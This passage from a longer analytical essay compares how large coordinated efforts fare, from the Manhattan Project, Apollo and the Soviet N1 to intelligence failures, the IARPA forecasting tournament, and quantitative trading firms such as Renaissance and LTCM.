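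If each engine works 99 percent of the time, all five on the Saturn V's first stage work on 95 percent of flights, but all thirty on the Soviet N1's work on only 74 percent. The N1 could in principle keep flying after losing a few engines if its control system responded correctly. In July 1969 the system shut down nearly all of them seconds after launch, and the rocket fell back and destroyed the pad. Like the Americans, the Soviet engineers flew all the stages at once, but they had never built a stand to fire the complete first stage on the ground. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

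American laboratories had also competed to enrich uranium, so competition alone didn't doom the Soviet effort. But Groves had enough money to try several methods and the authority to decide how they would fit together. The Soviet design bureaus had powerful patrons, shared a smaller budget, and could undo each other's plans. The landing programme also lost the person most able to hold it together when Korolev died in 1966.

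### Less famous programmes

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were chosen because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such programmes work. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is one of the best-known disappointments. In 1982 the trade ministry brought researchers from rival electronics companies into a new institute to build computers that could draw logical conclusions and understand ordinary language. Over ten years the project spent about 54 billion yen, or some $400 million. The institute produced working parallel machines and trained many researchers, but hardly anyone bought the technology. It had committed to one style of programming, based on formal logic, and to special hardware that soon lost its advantage as ordinary chips got faster. As a share of national output, however, the project's yearly budget was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's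 at its peak, so it is a poor test of what a crash programme can do.

The War on Cancer began in 1971, when President Nixon asked for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the Moon. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years, before adjusting for inflation. Yet the US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose by about 8 percent between 1975 and 1991. It then fell by about a third by 2022, partly because fewer people smoked and partly because of earlier detection and better treatment. Treatment now saves most children with leukaemia, a disease that used to kill most of them. The research did a great deal of good, but it took much longer than Apollo. Cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 nobody understood the genetic changes that cause them, so researchers had no equivalent of Apollo's Saturn V rocket to build.

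Energy research did not lack money either. The Congressional Research Service puts federal spending on energy technology between 1974 and 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, almost as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Most observers consider the energy effort less successful. The government wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It had been the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but new energy technology had to compete on price with oil, which became much cheaper in the 1980s.

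*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, covers a wider sample of more than 16,000 large projects, including railways, dams, power stations and computer systems. Just under half came in on budget, 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Some critics think that Flyvbjerg exaggerates overruns by measuring them from early estimates, made before a project's scope was settled.

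Flyvbjerg's figures measure how well people keep their promises, not how much they can do. The Manhattan Project would fail his test badly, because it cost about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Apollo cost close to the $20 billion that NASA's head, James Webb, gave Congress as an estimate in 1961, partly because he had added several billion to his engineers' figure. Flyvbjerg's data are a good reason to distrust the budget of any similarly ambitious project, but they can't show how likely it is to reach its goal.

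The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each had a goal that anyone could check. A laboratory could not keep its funding indefinitely by claiming progress, because the bomb would either explode or not. Most of the science was known, though the engineering was not. By 1941 physicists understood fission well enough to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, and Newton's laws were enough to plan a route to the Moon. Both programmes had money and first claim on scarce materials and people because political leaders believed a dangerous enemy might succeed first.

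The failures suggest that several of these conditions matter. The Soviet lunar programme had the same goal as Apollo and much the same science, but less money and divided authority. Cancer researchers had money and strong political support but lacked the underlying science. These cases are too few to show whether every condition is necessary, or how far extra money could make up for missing knowledge.

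### Effects on the rest of the economy

A crash programme might also be worth its cost because of what other people learn from it. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded American wartime work on radar, penicillin and early atomic research. They compared patents across clusters, each one technology field in one county, and included Manhattan Project patents. Clusters with more and less OSRD funding had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no OSRD funding.

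Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory was, had ten times its pre-war level of communications patents by 1965. Continued government funding did not explain the general pattern. New companies moved or started near the wartime laboratories, and inventors unconnected with the original contracts also became more productive.

Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other places, which lost the inventors who moved to Massachusetts. To look for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. Patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50 percent more in the United States. That suggests a real gain, although the war had done far more damage to the other two countries. They are unsure whether the results would hold today, when the research system is much larger and ideas spread more easily.

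The space race seems to have had a much smaller effect. NASA hired companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in the published version of *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies that the Soviet space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in them. These industries grew 35 to 50 percent relative to others, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both researchers. Neighbouring industries and counties gained little, and productivity hardly rose, even by 1992.

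Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general (Florida State University, 2026). Kantor argues that the return was lower because Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. The study covers only manufacturing, so it would miss benefits from satellites or university research. But if Kantor is right, the reliance on known science that helped Apollo reach the Moon on time also limited what others could learn from it.

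### What the nuclear monopoly brought

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which were as likely as any product of pooled talent to let one organization dominate the rest. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for eleven months, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of mainland China.

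One explanation is that the monopoly was militarily weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

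Other scholars emphasize what Americans were willing to do. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that revulsion against using the bomb began to restrain American leaders soon after Hiroshima. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. But the public wanted its soldiers home, and Groves had expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty years to build a bomb, so there seemed to be no hurry.

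Nuclear weapons may also be poorly suited to making threats. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined about 200 military threats that states made to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and other states about 32 percent. Nuclear states may have taken on harder disputes, so the bomb did not necessarily make their threats less effective. But an opponent who doubts that anyone would destroy a city over a border or a blockade has little reason to give in.

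The monopoly may still have had large effects that are hard to see. Without the American bomb, Stalin might have pushed further in Berlin or Iran. The four years also can't show what a longer lead would have brought, because the Soviet Union caught up before the United States had built many weapons. The American arsenal passed a thousand bombs in 1953, by which time any attack would have risked nuclear retaliation.

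## Intelligence agencies and forecasting teams

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviets would most probably have their first bomb in mid-1953. Governments pay intelligence agencies to find out what other countries are hiding and to judge what those countries will do. The United States spends more on this than any other country is known to spend.

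For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave $78.1 billion to the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and other national agencies, and $30.9 billion to military intelligence, for a total of $109 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The agencies keep their staff numbers secret, so the best figures are old. In 2013 the Washington Post published details of a leaked budget that listed 107,035 employees in the national programme. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, said that national and military intelligence together involved about 200,000 people. Most of them collect information or run the systems that carry it, and a minority write assessments.

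### Facts in separate agencies

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that American agencies had several of the relevant facts but had not put them together. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda suspect, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not get either man onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates terrorism inside the country, began looking for them only then. The two men, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon, had lived openly in San Diego, where they rented rooms from an FBI informant for a time.

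The FBI also failed to share information internally. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The next month, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had worried his instructors. They had never seen the Phoenix memo, and headquarters thought they had too little evidence for a warrant to search his laptop. Later in August, a New York agent asked to join the search for Mihdhar. Headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases, which it believed the rules kept separate from intelligence. The Commission concluded that headquarters had misunderstood the rules.

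A warning that depends on several facts is a conjunctive task, meaning that it fails if any one of them is missing. If it needs three facts, and each independently has an even chance of reaching the right analyst, all three arrive only one time in eight. Hiring more people to collect facts does not improve those odds, and may worsen them by giving the analyst more to read.

People can easily exaggerate how close intelligence agencies came to preventing an attack. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that signs of an attack look clear afterwards because people forget the mass of irrelevant reports that surrounded them. The 9/11 Commission also acknowledged that it could not know whether any particular step would have stopped the plotters, because they were flexible.

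### What secrecy costs

Intelligence agencies have a good reason to limit who knows each fact. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 10 percent if a hundred people know the secret, and 63 percent if a thousand do. Each extra person might notice something the others missed, but might also be a spy. The need for secrecy therefore hinders coordination more as more people share information, and faster communication can make the problem worse.

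American agencies shared more information with each other after 2001, partly because the 9/11 Commission had urged them to. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department then cut off the network's access to its cables, which also shut out people who had used them properly.

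### An assumption that every agency shared

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

The Robb–Silberman commission, which the president appointed to investigate, reported in 2005 that analysts had started by assuming Iraq was hiding weapons. They had some reason to, since inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agencies had thought. Analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again, but they came to demand proof that it had no weapons instead of proof that it had them. When they found no evidence of a programme, they took this as a sign that Iraq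 was good at hiding it, so hardly any finding could have changed their minds.

The dispute over some aluminium tubes shows how strong the assumption was. The CIA thought Iraq was buying the tubes to make centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets, but it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's small intelligence bureau dissented from that conclusion.

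Many reports also came from the same source. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His reports, about a hundred in all, made analysts think they had a large body of evidence. By the formula for shared errors, ten agencies whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would count as 1.2 independent ones.

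The failure to stop the September 11 attacks came mainly from divided information and the failure of the Iraq estimate mainly from correlated error, but each involved both problems. Some CIA officers doubted Curveball, but their doubts did not reach the people preparing the case for war, and before September 2001 most officials had assumed that al-Qaeda would strike abroad. The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Wider sharing might have led the FBI to Mihdhar sooner, but it would also have exposed more analysts to Curveball's false stories.

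The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis of Iraq would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion, because Saddam Hussein did behave like someone with weapons to hide. Political pressure may also have mattered, although the Robb–Silberman commission found no case in which it had changed a judgement. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, replied in 2006 that analysts knew which conclusions the administration would welcome, and that this had influenced them without anyone giving orders.

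Both failures led the agencies to adopt formal standards for sound reasoning, but it takes several people to apply them reliably. In *Better Together*, fifteen trained raters used the standards to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but group averages were reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report.

### Breaking Enigma at Bletchley Park

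At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, adding thousands of people worked. The centre grew from roughly 200 staff in 1939 to about 9,000 in early 1945, around three quarters of them women. Its best-known target was Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through a set of rotors and a plugboard. The German army's version had about 159 million million million possible settings, and operators changed the setting every day.

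Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and gave Britain their methods shortly before the war. At Bletchley, codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the standard heading of a weather report. An electromechanical device called a bombe, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, then ran through the 17,576 rotor positions and rejected those where the guess led to a contradiction. Staff tried each remaining setting on a copy of an Enigma machine. If German text came out, they had the correct setting and could read every other message sent on that network that day.

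This made the problem easy to divide. The machine used three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 60 arrangements, and separate bombes could test different arrangements without exchanging information. Only one had to succeed, and codebreakers could soon tell when an answer was wrong. An analyst who wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had no such way to check.

At Bletchley Park, more staff gave faster results. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill that a shortage of clerks, typists and machine operators was holding up their work, and he ordered his staff to give them what they needed. Other groups translated the messages, indexed the names in them and passed the results to commanders, as on a production line. Strict secrecy inside Bletchley did less harm than secrecy among American agencies did before the September 2001 attacks,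 because most people at Bletchley could do their part without knowing anyone else's.

Despite its size, Bletchley could not read the messages of Germany's Atlantic submarines for about ten months after the German navy added a fourth rotor to their cipher machines in February 1942. It recovered with the help of codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading one of the main British convoy ciphers, even though Germany had split its codebreaking among at least six rival organizations. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became its official historian, estimated that its work shortened the war by at least two years, but nobody can test that estimate.

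### The IARPA forecasting tournament

Forecasts are harder to check than ciphers, but others can score a forecaster's record if the forecaster gives probabilities for clearly defined events. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find out how to improve such forecasts. Five university groups competed on hundreds of questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's prime minister before 2012. Each group could recruit anyone and combine their answers in any way.

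Forecasters aimed for the lowest Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities they gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe its first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers took part at the start, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams that discussed questions online. After the first year they put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams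 of twelve. The average scores in the second year, by when people made the forecasts, were:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the period a question was open, trained teams had error scores 28 percent lower than untrained people working alone, and superforecasters had error scores 51 percent lower. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

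The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that, over all four years, training of less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 percent.

The gain from teams is more surprising, because people who talk to each other may pick up each other's mistakes. In the first year, the researchers also had some people work alone but see others' forecasts. These forecasters did better than people who couldn't see others' forecasts, but worse than teams, whose members could share articles and explain their reasons. Team members had little to gain from misleading each other, since their pay did not depend on accuracy and everyone could see the team's score. The teams had at most 25 people, so their results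 can't show how well thousands would deliberate.

Selecting the best forecasters appears to have brought the largest gain, but the superforecasters' advantage had several causes. They had shown ability, worked with other able people, and put in far more effort. They updated their forecasts often, making 7.8 per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck was not the main explanation. Lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the top performers did not do so in either of two successive years.

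Finally, the project combined the forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense if people know different things. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence and arrives at 70 percent. Together their evidence justifies about 84 percent, since the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9). But if both read the same newspaper article, the right answer is still 70 percent, and the algorithm's forecast would be too high.

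Good methods did not protect forecasters from shared errors. In September 2011 they were asked whether there would be a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the usual rate, and sensibly went lower as weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

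### Volunteers against analysts with secret information

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best forecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. The evidence for this famous claim is less direct than it sounds.

The agencies had their own prediction market on a classified network, where analysts bet on events with play money and the prices served as forecasts. An IARPA study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared it with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. But they acknowledge that this method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and that nobody has directly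 compared superforecasters alone with the analysts.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb attributes part of the gap to how the project combined its forecasts. When volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' forecasts, so much of the project's advantage may have come from the algorithm that combined them. The study also picked the best of many methods after seeing the results, which could have exaggerated that advantage, although several other methods came within 2 percent of the best one.

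Even a tie would be remarkable, since the volunteers had no secret information. But the analysts were betting alongside their regular work, and one reader pointed out in the discussion of Arb's review that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble. Secrecy also limited who could trade on the classified market, and markets with few traders tend to produce inaccurate prices.

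The agencies normally produce written reports, not market forecasts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the two on 99 questions. Because the reports used phrases such as "likely", five analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the analysts had given their own forecasts just beforehand, and that these seem to have influenced their estimates. Analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports. The analysts' own forecasts scored 0.194 (lower is better), almost the same as the market's 0.188, while the forecasts they attributed to the reports scored 0.252. The reports' poor score may therefore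 reflect the difficulty of turning prose into numbers more than any weakness in the reports.

### How often analysts are right

The public hears about intelligence failures more often than successes. A foiled plot may stay secret to protect the source, and a correct forecast that nothing will happen is rarely news. If an agency makes a thousand forecasts a year and gets 95 percent right, critics still have fifty errors to cite. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars and officials think the agencies' reputation is based on a handful of cases, but nobody can check because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

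Canada is an exception. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for a unit that advises government leaders (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). They were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, as when a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to events that happen 90 percent of the time. Mandel and Irwin also found high accuracy and underconfidence over a longer period (2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

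Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that many of the questions may have been easy. Only 4 percent of the forecasts looked a year or more ahead, and over half earned perfect or nearly perfect scores. One forecast, published in Policy Options, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which is true of most countries most of the time. But the best teams in the tournament scored about as well as the Canadians on forecasts over similar periods. Professional analysts can forecast well under ordinary conditions. Routine forecasts are weaker evidence of how well they can predict rare events like the September 11 attacks, which matter most and provide too few cases to score.

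### Opponents who adapt

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that some intelligence failures are inevitable because most fixes for one kind of error make another more likely. An agency that missed an attack can warn more readily next time, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 reports concern real plots, and analysts flag 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. They will flag about 1,000 harmless reports and nine or ten about real plots, so more than 99 percent of their warnings will be wrong.

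Leaders who get too many false alarms stop listening to warnings. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilized its army because Egypt seemed about to attack, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in October, Israeli military intelligence thought the troops were on exercises until hours before the war began.

Betts's argument shows that agencies can't eliminate failure, but it leaves open whether they can reduce it. The tournament's forecasters got better at distinguishing real risks from false ones, so they could miss fewer events without raising more alarms. However, nobody was trying to fool those forecasters in particular, as governments sometimes do with intelligence agencies. In 1995 American officials confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test. India put off the test, and its engineers learned what the satellites could see. Before the tests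 of May 1998, they worked mostly at night and put their equipment back where it had been before the satellites passed over, and the CIA learned of the tests from the Indian government's announcement.

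## Quantitative trading firms

Like intelligence analysts, traders face opponents who adapt, but they usually learn much sooner whether they were right. A trader who correctly predicts that a share will rise can buy it, sell it later and keep the difference, without building a factory or finding customers. Better thinking therefore makes money more directly in finance than in almost any other field. Quantitative trading firms hire mathematicians, physicists and programmers to look for patterns in prices, and use computers to trade on those patterns automatically.

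The patterns can be very weak. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. If each trade wins or loses one dollar, the expected gain over 100 independent trades is $1.50 and the standard deviation is about $10, so luck matters far more than skill. Over a million such trades, the expected gain is $15,000 and the standard deviation is about $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

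### The Medallion fund

Jim Simons, a mathematician who had broken codes for the US government, founded Renaissance and started its Medallion fund in 1988 with $20 million. The firm later had about 300 employees, some 90 of them with doctorates. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, reproduce Zuckerman's yearly figures for the fund, which give these averages:

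| | Size | Yearly profit before fees | Yearly return before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 53% |
| 2002–2009 | $5.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 81% |
| 2010–2018 | $9.8 billion | $7.1 billion | 72% |

Over the 31 years, the fund's returns averaged 66 percent before fees and 39 percent after them. From 2002 Renaissance took 5 percent of the fund each year and then 44 percent of the remaining profit, so a return of 76.4 percent in 2018 left investors with 40 percent. By then nearly all the investors were current or former employees, because Renaissance had closed the fund to new outside money in 1993 and later bought out most of the outside investors.

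Medallion's sizes, profits and returns before fees became public through Zuckerman's book, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit, Professor Claims*. A 2007 Bloomberg profile of Simons provides a partial check, giving a return after fees of 38.5 percent a year from the end of 1989 through 2006. Fortune (2024) put the average at almost 40 percent through 2023. Figures for single years are less certain. For 2016, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports a return of 25 percent after fees, while Zuckerman reports 35.6 percent.

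In 2018 Medallion made about $25 million before fees for each Renaissance employee. Goldman Sachs earned $10.5 billion that year with 36,600 employees, or less than $300,000 each. Goldman's figure is after pay and taxes, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

Renaissance's researchers worked on one shared trading system, and their bonuses depended on the fund's total profit. In Holmström's simplest model of a team, 300 people who share their output equally make hardly any effort. But a 1/300 share of an extra $100 million is more than $300,000, which is a strong incentive for one person. Researchers could also read each other's code, so slacking was easier to notice than it is when a group pulls on a rope.

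### What the cap on size cost

Renaissance held Medallion near $5 billion for most of the 2000s and near $10 billion after that, and paid out the profits instead of reinvesting them. The fund's total trading profit was a little over $100 billion. Guo and Liu point out that if the original $20 million had compounded at more than 60 percent a year, it would have reached about $78 trillion by the end of 2018.

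Guo and Liu illustrate the difference with a fund that can hold only 100 dollars and earns 50 percent in each of two years. The investor ends with 200 dollars, but would have had 225 by reinvesting the first year's profit. For Medallion, they use similar reasoning to estimate a compounded annual return of 31.8 percent before fees, with 51.8 percent for 1988–2001 and 19.1 percent for 2002–2018. They assume that profits earned nothing after leaving the fund, so investors could have done better by investing those profits elsewhere. The 60 percent figures are still a fair measure of how well Renaissance used the money it kept in the fund.

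Guo and Liu suggest that $10 billion may be the most Medallion can use, but Zuckerman's figures don't establish this. When the fund's average size rose by $4.6 billion after 2009, its yearly profit rose by $2.9 billion, so the extra money appears to have earned about 62 percent a year. Renaissance may have improved its methods enough to hide a falling return on added money, or it may have set the fund's size cap too low.

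The firm's funds for outsiders are better evidence that the best trades could absorb only a limited amount of money. Renaissance opened its Institutional Equities fund in 2005 and told investors that the fund could handle up to $100 billion. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, found the results of this fund and a later one, Diversified Alpha, "relatively mundane" beside Medallion's. The gap varied from year to year. In 2016 Institutional Equities returned 21.5 percent after fees and Diversified Alpha 10.7 percent, according to Morningstar. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent, while Institutional Equities lost about a fifth of its value and Diversified Alpha about a third.

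The same company ran all three funds, so the quality of its staff can't explain the gap. Medallion traded much more often, and a trader can put only a little money into a short-lived price error because her own orders move the price. If she expects a share to rise by 0.2 percent, but her order pushes the price up by 0.2 percent, she gains nothing. The employees also had a reason to keep the best ideas for their own fund, but that can't explain why they took their own profits out of Medallion, which was earning 70 percent a year. They probably thought a larger fund would earn a lower return.

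### The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was another small firm with exceptional staff. John Meriwether, who had run bond trading at Salomon Brothers, started the fund in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund returned over 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

A typical trade involved two US government bonds that promised almost the same payments. The newest bond usually cost slightly more because it was easier to sell. LTCM bought the older one, borrowed and sold the newer one, and waited for the prices to converge. The gain on each trade was tiny, so the fund multiplied it with borrowed money. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of its own, according to the economist Franklin Edwards in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999),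 and it held assets worth roughly 25 times as much.

A fund with 25 dollars of assets for each dollar of its own capital loses everything if the assets fall by 4 percent. If they fall by 2 percent, it loses half its capital, and the ratio of assets to capital rises from 25 to 49, so the fund becomes far riskier without buying anything.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors worldwide rushed to buy the assets that were safest and easiest to sell. The prices LTCM had expected to converge moved apart. The fund lost about 44 percent of its capital that month and most of the rest in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then brought the fund's main creditors together, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion for a 90 percent stake. The President's Working Group, a committee of US financial regulators, treated excessive leverage as the main policy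 issue in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

The partners lost some $1.9 billion of their own money in the collapse, so agency costs don't explain it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage* (2003) that the fund's success had led others to imitate it. Banks and rival funds held many of the same positions, also with borrowed money. When some of them had to sell, they pushed prices further against everyone else, who then had to sell too.

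Imitation also undid the fund's diversification. LTCM traded largely unrelated assets in many countries, and MacKenzie reports that the correlations between its positions had typically been 0.1 or lower. During the crisis the correlations rose to about 0.7, because the same people were selling all of the positions. By the formula for shared errors, twenty equal positions count as about 7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but only 1.4 at 0.7.

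Something similar happened to quantitative stock funds in August 2007. Goldman Sachs's Global Alpha fund fell by more than 25 percent, and Morgan Stanley's quantitative traders lost $390 million in one day, according to Bloomberg. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to reconstruct the episode by simulating a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7 percent in three days and regained almost 6 percent on the fourth. A fund with eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital would have lost more than half its capital in those three days and might have had to sell before the rebound. Khandani and Lo inferred that one large fund had sold quickly and forced others with similar positions to follow, though they couldn't observe the funds' holdings.

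### Why skill may show up as size

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explained how managers can be skilled even if their investors earn no more than they would from an index fund, which simply holds the whole market. A linear version of their model is enough to show how this works. Let a fund's return above the index, before fees, be

a − bq

where a is what the manager could earn on the first dollar, q is the size of the fund, and b is how much each extra billion dollars lowers the return. If the fee is f, investors receive a − bq − f. While this is positive, they put more money in, and when it is negative, they take money out. The fund stops changing size when

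q = (a − f)/b

If a is 10 percent, f is 2 percent and b is 1 percent per billion dollars, then q is 8 billion.

| Fund size | Return before fees | Return after fees | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 8% | 6% | $160 million |
| $5 billion | 5% | 3% | $250 million |
| $8 billion | 2% | 0% | $160 million |
| $10 billion | 0% | −2% | $0 |

At $8 billion, the manager collects $160 million in fees and the investors do no better than the index. A manager twice as skilled, with an a of 20 percent, would attract $18 billion and collect $360 million, but the investors would still only match the index. This also explains why investors move money into funds that have done well, even though past performance doesn't predict future returns. If a good year convinces investors that a is 11 percent rather than 10, they add a billion dollars, and the expected return after fees falls back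 to that of the index.

The fund makes the most money at $5 billion, where q = a/2b. People who invest only their own wealth would stop there and keep the whole $250 million, so under this model, Renaissance's employees have a reason to cap their fund. A skilled manager with outside investors can also collect the whole $250 million by charging a 5 percent fee, since the fund will then settle at $5 billion.

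In a 2002 version of their paper, Berk and Green fitted their full model to data on fund flows and survival rates. The data were consistent with 80 percent of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. That estimate depends on the model being right. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that the model mishandles cases where investment gains or losses move a fund away from its best size. In his alternative model, managers claim to be skilled at using public information, and investors gradually learn whether they are.

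### Measuring the decline in returns

Researchers can't estimate b just by comparing large funds with small ones. In the example, the $8 billion fund and the $18 billion fund both earn 2 percent before fees, so size appears to have no effect. But the larger fund has a better manager, who makes up for the return it loses because of its size.

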